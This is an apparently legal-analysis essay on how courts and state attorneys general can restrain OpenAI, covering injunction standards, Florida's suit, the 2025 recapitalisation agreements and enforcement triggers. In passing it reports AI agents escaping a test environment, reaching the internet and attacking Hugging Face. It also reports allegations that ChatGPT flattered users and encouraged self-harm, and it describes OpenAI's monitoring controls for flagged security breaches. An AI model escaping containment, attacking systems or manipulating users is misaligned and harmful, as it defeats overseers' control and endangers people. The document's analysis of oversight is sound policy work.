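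OpenAI has already lost interim rulings when the request was narrow. Cameo, a service that sells personalised celebrity videos, objected to OpenAI's use of its name for a feature in the video generator Sora. Judge Eumi Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a *Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) on 21 November. In February, she banned the name for as long as the case lasts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI could comply by renaming the feature.

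### When a public enforcer need not prove irreparable harm

Legislatures and courts often excuse governments from part of the test. If Congress or a state legislature has banned a practice and authorised injunctions against it, a judge can treat the violation itself as harm to the public. The statute that lets the Federal Trade Commission seek a preliminary injunction requires the judge to weigh the equities and the Commission's chance of winning, and does not mention irreparable harm.

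In California the leading case is IT Corp. v. County of Imperial (1983), in which a county accused a waste company of breaking the terms of its land-use permit. The state Supreme Court held that if a public body will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, which a large AI developer facing a halt would certainly try to do. If the defendant succeeds, the judge compares the harm to each side.

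Governments can get injunctions more easily in Florida. In Ware v. Polk County (2005), a state appeal court said that judges presume irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, its power to protect health, safety and welfare. Florida's judges may also excuse the state from posting a bond, but the state must still show that it will probably win.

These advantages do not guarantee speed either. In August 2020 California's attorney general won a preliminary injunction requiring Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. The Court of Appeal suspended the order during the appeal and upheld it in October. Twelve days later voters approved a ballot measure that exempted the companies, and the order never took effect.

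### Musk's failed request in March 2025

On 29 November 2024 Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit business. His co-plaintiffs were his company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director. The judge refused on 4 March 2025, 95 days later.

The judge found too little evidence for Musk's claim that OpenAI broke competition law by telling investors not to fund its rivals. She rejected his complaint that OpenAI and Microsoft shared sensitive information through overlapping board members, because the two members had already left OpenAI's board. She also refused to bar deals with companies in which OpenAI's insiders had a stake.

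Musk came closest to getting an order with his claim about the promise to remain a charity. The judge thought the evidence that his gifts had created a trust or a contract was about evenly balanced, which was not enough. But she accepted that a charity would cause irreparable harm if it used the public's money to turn itself unlawfully into a business. She also thought that if a trust existed, it would not be unfair to hold OpenAI to its existing structure for a short time, since Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

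Under the sliding scale, a judge could have granted an injunction on those findings. Gonzalez Rogers instead offered an early trial on the core claims in the autumn of 2025. Musk and OpenAI proposed December, and she settled on the spring of 2026. OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, 238 days after her ruling and about six months before the trial began.

An early trial doesn't replace an interim order unless the defendant promises to wait for the verdict. Musk could have asked for such a promise, or for a fixed period of notice before the deal closed, as a condition of the new schedule. He would probably have needed one even if he had sued in time, because new shareholders had rights by the time of the trial. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did more to delay the deal than he did, because OpenAI waited for their reviews.

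### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida filed a consumer case against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 in the state court for Highlands County, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's alleged role in a deadly shooting at Florida State University, Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reported. The civil suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. It also asks for an order against collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

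OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court, calling OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accusing the company of trying to delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). By 10 September the federal court had sent the case back, saying that state consumer claims did not fall under its jurisdiction merely because they relied on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

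State judges lose control of a case while it is in federal court. Florida's case returned to state court 101 days after the state sued. A developer can try to move nearly any state claimant's case to federal court. With a reasonable argument for federal jurisdiction, it usually pays nothing if the case is sent back. An enforcer should include this delay in O.

Florida filed its motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September, 18 days after the news of the return. By then it wanted much more than it had in June. Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, lists the requests, which face different objections:

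| What Florida wants | Likely objection |
|---|---|
| No new models without independent safety guardrails | The work takes place outside Florida, and the terms are vague |
| No minors in Florida using ChatGPT | Adults would have to prove their age |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent | A federal law already covers this |
| No misleading claims about safety, reliability or accuracy | The judge would have to find claims misleading before trial |
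| No first-person language or other humanlike manner | It restricts what a product may express |
| No features that prolong conversations | Useful answers also prolong conversations |

Florida's request about new models relies on incidents that mostly became public after June, including the attack on Hugging Face. An interim order should protect what the trial can decide, so Florida has to connect those incidents to the claims in its complaint or amend the complaint.

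Florida also used statements by OpenAI's leaders against the company. According to the motion, the defendants had asked the government to "tie them to the mast", as Ulysses asked his sailors to do before they passed the Sirens. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

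A judge can consider such statements because a party's own words are admissible against it. They are useful evidence that restraint is in the public interest, and they make it harder for OpenAI to call restraint absurd. But Altman had not asked anyone to stop OpenAI alone. At a staff meeting shortly before the motion, he discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri made the same distinction in his reply to Florida, offering to work on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

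Claims Journal, citing court records, reported that the motion was still pending on 13 November, 46 days after Florida filed it. No ruling had been reported by early December. Eight other states have since asked for limits on OpenAI's development of self-improving models.

### What OpenAI had already paused

In answer to Florida's motion, Pusateri also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models. The pause began before the motion, so it was not a concession to it.

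| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack |
| Before 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold | The attack, signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability, and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research |
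| 20 September, announced on 25 September | Training of its most capable models | A model had escaped its test environment and reached the internet |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns from internal testing |

The July and August entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Some of the work had already resumed when OpenAI published on 18 August, and according to Fortune (2026) other research and customer products continued throughout. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI's largest competitor, had also paused some AI training before Florida acted (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses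 some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

The September dates are less well documented. According to Pusateri's statement, quoted in Wheatley's *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (2026), the announcement came on the Friday before the motion. The start date and the account of the escape come from SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by The Verge. Wheatley also reported the cancelled release. OpenAI announced the cancellation on the day of the motion, but the concerns behind it had come up earlier, during testing.

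Florida's motion therefore did not cause the pause. The state's June lawsuit was already pending and may have influenced OpenAI, but the company did not mention the suit in August, when it cited the attack, Astra and the rapid progress of its own research.

The pause both weakens and strengthens Florida's motion. OpenAI can say that Florida doesn't need an order because the company has already stopped. Florida can answer that OpenAI may start again whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough. Courts are wary of defendants who stop on their own and then ask judges to drop the matter, since nothing prevents them from resuming. The pause also means that an order would burden OpenAI less. An order not to resume without agreed safeguards would preserve the status quo, whereas an order to stop ongoing training would change it. An enforcer should therefore file while a voluntary pause is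 still in force, even if filing then looks unnecessary.

### The chance of a harm that has never happened

Even a judge who takes AI risk seriously may find that the legal test gives too little weight to an unlikely disaster. Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for interim injunctions in American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products (1986). A judge should grant one if:

P × Hc > (1 − P) × Hd

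P is the chance that the claimant will win at trial. Hc is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants. Take the developer that would lose $300 million from a delayed release, assume it could never recover the money, and give the claimant a 30% chance of winning:

0.3 × Hc > 0.7 × $300 million

Hc > $700 million

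If the feared accident would cost $20 billion, a 3.5% chance of it before the trial would make the expected harm $700 million, and this formula would justify the order at any higher probability. A 4% chance would not be enough under Winter, because the claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, and 4% is not likely in the ordinary sense of the word.

The stricter rule exists to keep people from blocking almost any new technology by imagining an enormous harm and multiplying it by an invented probability. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010.

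AI claimants have better evidence, because agents have already escaped and attacked real systems. However, Walker and Lotz noted that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. A claimant would do better to name a smaller harm that is close to certain. If a developer is about to publish weights without a promised test, the claimant can show that the publication will happen and that nobody can take the weights back. The harm is then the lost chance to test first, and the claimant need not prove that a disaster will follow.

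### How far a Florida judge can reach

Only courts in a company's home states, which for OpenAI are Delaware and California, can hear claims about anything it does anywhere. In other states, a claim must relate to the company's dealings there. Florida can clearly sue in its own courts over what ChatGPT does to Floridians. It is less clear that a Florida judge can use those claims to control training runs in other states, and OpenAI couldn't limit the effects of such an order to Florida.

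The US Constitution also limits how far a state may regulate business elsewhere. In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. By analogy, Florida would take less legal risk by asking only that OpenAI not offer a new model to Floridians until an independent expert has approved its safeguards. That order would not prevent another escape during testing, when nobody in Florida is using the model. A California court is the better place to seek an order covering testing, because its authority over OpenAI is not in doubt.

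### Free speech and federal law

The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, and OpenAI can invoke it most convincingly against the request about first-person language. The law is unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's death declined to rule at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, so an order against false safety claims is easier to defend. Training a model looks like conduct, while publishing its weights is closer to speech because federal appeals courts have treated computer code as expression. Those courts still allow restrictions aimed at what the code does.

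Federal law may also override state law, a defence called pre-emption. In September, the federal court rejected only complete pre-emption, an extreme version that would have turned Florida's claims into federal ones. OpenAI can still argue in state court that the federal children's privacy statute displaces Florida's claims about data. In Jones v. Google (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument because the state claims required the same conduct as the federal statute. The defence is weaker against an order on new models, because there is little federal regulation for such an order to contradict. Claims Journal noted in November that the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale.

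### Writing an order that a judge can supervise

"Independent safety guardrails" is too vague for an injunction. A judge can punish a company for contempt only if the order was clear about what the company had to do. "New model" is also unclear, since it could mean a fresh training run, an update or a smaller copy of an old system. Even clear orders are hard to enforce. In 2021 Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Appeals delayed most of the order until January 2024, and in April 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed it.

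A broad halt could also do damage. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make models more honest, so an order against all training would stop safety work too. In August OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which suggests that it expected a long pause to hurt that work. A halt would leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue, and Florida might not have to post a bond to cover the company's losses if the order was wrong.

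OpenAI has already published more precise terms than Florida's. Its August statement requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what is being monitored. Because OpenAI wrote these rules itself, it would find it hard to argue that they are vague or ruinous. A judge could order the company to keep the controls until trial, let an outside expert inspect the logs, and give 21 days' notice before relaxing any control.

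It could also agree to such an order without admitting wrongdoing. Florida would then avoid the dispute over probability and much of the dispute over the order's reach, and a judge could enforce the order through contempt. Altman could accept Uthmeier's challenge this way and still refuse everything else in the motion.

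## What an attorney general can do that others cannot

An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, sues on behalf of the public and does not need to have been injured. Florida, for example, asked a judge to restrain OpenAI without having to show that it had lost money or relied on a promise. Attorneys general also have powers that help them act in time, and California's attorney general has some of the strongest.

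California's Government Code, as published on Public.law, gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets (section 12598). The attorney general can sue a charity under trust, corporate or consumer law, suspend its registration, and recover the cost of lawyers and experts from the defendants. A court cannot modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case (section 12591). So if Musk's gifts did create a trust, he and OpenAI could not have loosened its terms in a settlement between themselves.

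### Demanding documents before any lawsuit

A private claimant usually has to sue before a company must hand over internal documents, as Musk did to get Greg Brockman's notes, but an attorney general can send a subpoena while still deciding whether anyone has done wrong. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or to make sure that a company is obeying the law. An attorney general seeking documents therefore seldom faces the arguments over imminent harm that defeated Tamlyn Hunt.

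On 24 August, Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Iowa Attorney General (2026) had sent a letter on behalf of a group of states about the attack on Hugging Face on 4 August. The eighth of Alabama's 16 requests was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

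Those employees would be the best witnesses to a skipped test, but some may stop putting concerns in writing if doing so puts their names in a state's files. OpenAI can also object that a request with no date limit is too broad. A request for only the test records of one named model would be easier to defend and quicker to enforce.

The largest inquiry began on 12 June 2026, when New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). It concerns user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public days earlier. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose significant legal proceedings, including any they know a government is considering, so an inquiry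 at that moment puts pressure on a company even if no state sues.

A company can also be slow to answer a subpoena. California sued OpenAI about seven weeks after serving its own subpoena, accusing the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). A state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but doing so adds to P, the preparation time.

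### Hearing of a deal before it closes

Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code (Public.law) requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. Transactions in the usual course of its activities are exempt, and the attorney general can waive the notice.

The California Attorney General's regulations in the *California Code of Regulations* define "substantially all" as at least 75% of the value of a charity's assets. Related transactions count as one, so a charity cannot avoid the duty to give notice by selling its assets in four parts. A notice that omits required information does not count as filed. If a charity sends an incomplete notice on 1 March and supplies the missing facts on 15 March, the 20 days start on 15 March.

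A charity as rich as the OpenAI Foundation could still sell a great deal below that threshold. If it owned little besides its $130 billion stake in the company, the threshold would be:

75% × $130 billion = $97.5 billion

Section 5913 may not apply to OpenAI, because it belongs to the law on nonprofits formed in California and OpenAI's nonprofit was formed in Delaware. In a letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) referred to the "purported inapplicability" of the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of a company's home state governs its internal decisions. The memorandum that OpenAI signed that October records that it gave notice of its recapitalisation on 10 and 13 October. It closed the deal on 28 October, 18 and 15 days later. If the section did apply, Bonta could have waived any shortfall in notice.

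The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported in January of that year, nine months before the deal closed, that the California attorney general's office had asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity.

A 20-day notice period gives an attorney general very little time unless an investigation is already under way. The office's policy is to try to respond within 60 days to requests to approve insider deals or changes to a charity's articles. A notice doesn't stop a transaction, so an attorney general who objects has to persuade a judge before the period ends. Notices normally go into the charity's public file, apart from confidential documents, so a donor or director who checks the file may learn of a deal in time to act.

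### Ten years to sue over charitable assets

Musk lost because he missed the three-year deadline to sue for breach of a charitable trust. California's attorney general has ten years under section 12596 of the Government Code (Public.law). If that period began with the capped-profit announcement in March 2019, it will end in March 2029, seven years after Musk's deadline. The state's claim doesn't depend on what Musk knew or when he knew it.

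The ten-year period also applies to suits against people who aid or abet certain breaches by a charity or its directors. California Legislature (2015) describes a bill that extended the period to more of the attorney general's claims, including those under the rules on involuntary trusts, which treat someone who wrongfully holds property as holding it for its rightful owner. Musk's claim against Microsoft failed along with his trust claim, but California could in theory still bring a similar one. It would have to prove that OpenAI broke a charitable trust and that Microsoft knowingly helped, which nobody has yet done.

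The longer deadline doesn't cover every claim an attorney general may want to bring. The four-year limit on unfair competition claims applies to the state too. The attorney general normally has ten years after a self-dealing transaction, one in which a charity's director has a material financial interest, to sue over it. The charity can shorten that to two years from the date it files a notice with all the material facts. If the attorney general approves the transaction, no court can grant a remedy for it, even to a director who voted against it.

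### Suing without a victim

An attorney general can sue under consumer law over a false safety claim without showing that a customer lost money because of it. In California, the state can also sue over a public nuisance without showing the special injury that a private person must show. The California Attorney General used both laws in the November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face attack, which named the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants.

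The state can also collect penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. This can add up to far more than the maximum of $1 million per violation under Senate Bill 53, because a misleading statement may count once for each time the company repeats it. In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation:

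$302 million / $1,250 ≈ 242,000 violations

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and imitate compassion, and that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. They argue that OpenAI misled consumers by calling ChatGPT safe. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT.

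Some of the states also want a judge to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values. This is the hardest request to defend. As with Florida's request about new models, it is unclear why a false claim about ChatGPT should let a distant judge control research in California. There is also no agreed test for demonstrating alignment.

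*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, compares the states' suits against OpenAI with consumer protection cases that won $942 million from Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta, compared with the eight suing OpenAI, seven of whom are Republicans. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users "that many other AI products lack".

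On the same day as the state suits, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year after the restructuring. The Commission has not announced a case.

### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

The agreements that ended the two states' reviews of OpenAI's recapitalisation are the best evidence of what an attorney general can get without suing. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, and her department hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

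OpenAI signed its memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions in the two documents. The table shows how a breach of the main concessions might be discovered.

| What OpenAI agreed to | A clear breach | Who would notice |
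|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors while it holds special "Class N" shares | The company gives investors a vote on directors without the nonprofit's written approval | Anyone who reads the company's public charter |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The board delays a safeguard to protect revenue | People in the meeting |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | The company releases a model that the committee told it to hold | Committee members and staff |
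| California gets 21 days' notice of certain changes | The nonprofit consents to one of them without complete notice | The attorney general, when the change becomes known |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | No such director by 28 October 2026 | Anyone who compares the two boards |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | A year without a report | Anyone |

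The control clause is weaker than it looks because the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board give up the Class N shares without a breach. California would get 21 days' notice if this changed who controlled the company, but it could not veto the change.

According to Not For Private Gain, the most important concession is the rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, and not profit, when they decide safety questions. Directors of other public benefit corporations may consider both. If OpenAI's board delayed a safety fix until after a share sale and recorded the sale as the reason in its minutes, the delay would be a breach, and the board could not defend it as a balance of interests that a judge might respect.

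Few boards would write that down. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, is best placed to notice it, because he may attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer and receives everything its directors receive about safety. To find out, an attorney general would need a subpoena or a frank answer at one of the quarterly meetings that the company's senior staff agreed to attend.

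The committee can also order measures short of halting a release. Its authority covers development as well as deployment, so it could have acted on the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the memorandum does not require the committee to use its powers, so failing to act is not a breach. OpenAI must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

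Besides a change of control, the 21-day notice covers a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special rights and a move of either headquarters out of California. The nonprofit must pay the state's reasonable costs of reviewing such a change, including outside experts. The headquarters clause also helps keep OpenAI within full reach of California's courts. Jennings secured "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", but her announcement doesn't give the number of days. Neither state gets notice before OpenAI releases a model or publishes its weights.

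The memorandum contains no penalty, no deadline for correcting a breach and no automatic consequence. Bonta would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it had already promised, and OpenAI would face contempt only if it then disobeyed that order.

Bonta's promise not to object to the recapitalisation depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him. If OpenAI withheld a material fact, he could still object. He also reserved all his rights, and the memorandum leaves other transactions open, so it does not obviously prevent a suit over the 2019 restructuring.

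OpenAI agreed in the memorandum that its nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California", and the preamble it signed describes the attorney general's authority over out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. This might help a future enforcer, because OpenAI would find it harder to argue that only Delaware may supervise the charity.

### The first year

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, 49 days before the deadline. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

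The two states worded the requirement differently. Jennings required at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that. Bonta required "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. If it means someone in office at the deadline, Christiano is enough. The purpose was to have another independent director, which favours the second reading, OpenAI's. Still, even the easiest clause to check can be read two ways, so such commitments need careful drafting.

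The nonprofit's board now has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. A majority is six, so Christiano and Kolter would have to persuade four of those nine before the nonprofit could overrule the company. A director who loses such a vote can still go to court under *Holt*, so Christiano's seat may matter more for the information he can see and bring to a judge than for his vote.

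The report card criticizes OpenAI more harshly on conflicts of interest and safety. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The critics also say that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, the last shortly before the Hugging Face attack, and removed an explicit reference to safety from its mission statement.

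These facts justify questions, but they aren't clear breaches. The memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI could change how it describes that mission elsewhere without amending the certificate. The critics also say the nonprofit must properly staff its safety committee. The text gives the nonprofit a right to the company's staff and resources but sets no minimum for the committee. Bonta could ask at a quarterly meeting whether the committee has requested more people and whether the company refused.

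California and Delaware both reopened their investigations of OpenAI within about a year. In early November, about a month after California's subpoena, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had also served a subpoena. Delaware supervises the nonprofit and can ask for documents that no outsider has seen, such as any showing what the safety committee knew about the tests before July.

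When California sued, it relied on consumer and nuisance law rather than the memorandum. Those laws carry penalties, and the state can more easily prove that an assurance was misleading than that directors had bad motives. So far the agreements have been more useful for getting information than for making OpenAI do anything it resisted.

### The case for the settlement

California Attorney General Bonta wrote in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation had secured three concessions: charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose, OpenAI would prioritise safety, and it would stay in California. Jennings said that a long and intensive negotiation had produced a structure that puts safety and security first.

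The attorneys general look most effective when the outcome is compared with OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control and which they stopped without a lawsuit. If they had sued, they would have had to win the argument over which state's law applied and prove that the plan violated the charity's purpose, probably through years of appeals.

OpenAI has never accepted that it needed correcting. In its May 2025 letter, it wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and that many of its critics' legal arguments failed when the facts were stated fairly. It could also point out that Christiano joined the board on time and that the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors.

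Critics wanted more than a promise of independence. LAist reported that Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a grantmaking charity, told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". A former OpenAI employee told CalMatters that the safety committee needed more independence to work well. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California groups, wanted the state to move the nonprofit's assets, which it said were worth at least $180 billion, to a separate charity.

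The critics' precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, in 1993. State regulators pressed it to compensate the public, and in 1996 about $3.2 billion went to two new health foundations. A similar solution for OpenAI would have given an independent charity a great deal of money. But if the charity sold its stake, it would have lost the power to choose OpenAI's directors, and if it kept the stake, it would have needed the same control rights that the attorneys general negotiated. The critics have a stronger case about the nonprofit's board, because the states could have required a majority of independent directors without taking anything from investors.

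The attorneys general were in a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed their approval to reassure investors, and part of a large promised investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on a restructuring by the end of 2025. That pressure on OpenAI ended once the deal closed.

### Why an attorney general may not act

An attorney general can decline to use any of these powers, and courts will almost never order one to sue. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI had already asked Bonta several times to investigate OpenAI when it wrote to him again about the Cerebras contract. The group can keep asking, but it probably cannot sue over the charity's assets itself. An attorney general may also be wrong about the law, as the California Supreme Court thought the attorney general was in *Holt*. A donor or director who has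 standing should therefore not let their own deadline to sue pass while waiting for the state.

Investigating an AI developer is expensive. Delaware needed an investment bank to value one transaction, and judging whether a test environment was secure takes experts whom the developers also want to hire. California can make OpenAI's nonprofit pay for reviewing changes that require 21 days' notice, under a clause that doesn't cover routine safety monitoring. The state can recover the cost of a charity lawsuit only after a court orders it, so the attorney general's office has to find the money first. States can reduce the burden by sharing the work, as 42 did with their subpoena, but a large coalition has to agree on what to ask for.

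Elections can change an office's priorities in the middle of a case. Voters in California and Delaware elected attorneys general in November 2026. In September, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) described an advertising campaign in the Democratic primary by a new political group linked to the AI industry. A company that depends on one small state's attorney general has a reason to care who holds the office, and advertising there costs less than in California. The spending doesn't show that any decision about OpenAI changed, and Delaware served its subpoena within two months of that report.

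California's ten-year deadline for bringing a claim gives some protection against an attorney general who is reluctant to act. A claim that arose in October 2025 lasts until October 2035, and voters will elect an attorney general three times in that period. The memorandum is less secure, because OpenAI and the attorney general can end it at any time by written agreement. It does not require them to tell the public first.

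An attorney general can do less once assets have moved. When OpenAI was a charity asking for permission, a letter from an attorney general could delay its plans. Since the recapitalisation, outside investors and employees have held shares that they would defend in court. A judge could still remove the nonprofit's directors, make them repay money or order the company to respect the safety committee. Cancelling the recapitalisation would be far harder, even though there are nine years left to sue.

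## Writing triggers that act before harm

California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable assets but can do nothing until the office hears of a breach. A trigger, a defined and observable event that starts a duty or a remedy without proof of harm, can shorten that wait. The parties or a legislature decide in advance what counts as a warning, so when one comes, the enforcer does not have to persuade a judge that a disaster is likely.

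### What makes a trigger work

If a developer promises to "delay any release that poses an unacceptable risk", nobody outside the company can tell when that duty begins, because the company decides what is unacceptable. A better clause would bar the developer from publishing a model's weights until 14 days after an outside tester's signed report appears on its website, a condition anyone can check.

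The second clause has the four properties that a trigger needs. Outsiders can observe the event, and it comes early enough to leave time before the point of no return. The trigger is hard to game, because the developer cannot escape it by changing a label or by not looking. It also has a default consequence, which takes effect unless somebody acts to prevent it. In this clause, the weights stay private until the report appears. Without such a clause, the release goes ahead by default, and an enforcer has to start a case to stop it.

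Few events have all four. Usually only the developer can see the earliest signs of danger, such as an odd result in an internal test, and public signs tend to come after the damage. A workable system therefore needs several triggers.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | How an outsider could detect it | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold: a model reaches a stated level of dangerous skill | Test results from the developer or an outside tester | Test weakly, late or not at all |
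| Missed procedure: a promised test or report does not appear | Compare the release date with the report's date | Publish a thin report, or call the release an update |
| Incident: a model does something it should not | Complaints from victims, or the developer's logs | Leave the logs unsearched, or dispute the definition |
| Corporate event: a sale, share listing or change of control | Company registers, share filings and notices | Split the deal, or license the technology instead of selling it |
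| Resignation or whistleblower report | Public statements, hotlines and regulators | Use secrecy agreements, or keep sensitive work away from protected staff |

Developers' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, found that every policy it studied sets thresholds for skills such as helping to develop biological weapons. Developers promise to tighten security for a model's weights and limit its deployment as it approaches a threshold. These triggers can take effect before anyone has misused the model.

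In August 2026, one such trigger led OpenAI to pause some internal work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided when work could resume. An enforcer could not have known that the threshold had been crossed if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

Outside testing would help, though the science is immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework because there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement or even skill with weapons of mass destruction. Legislators have instead used the amount of computing that goes into training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure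 or learning that it will be reached, so the duty can begin before training ends. A cloud provider's records could confirm the figure, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since better data or methods can make a model more capable without more computing.

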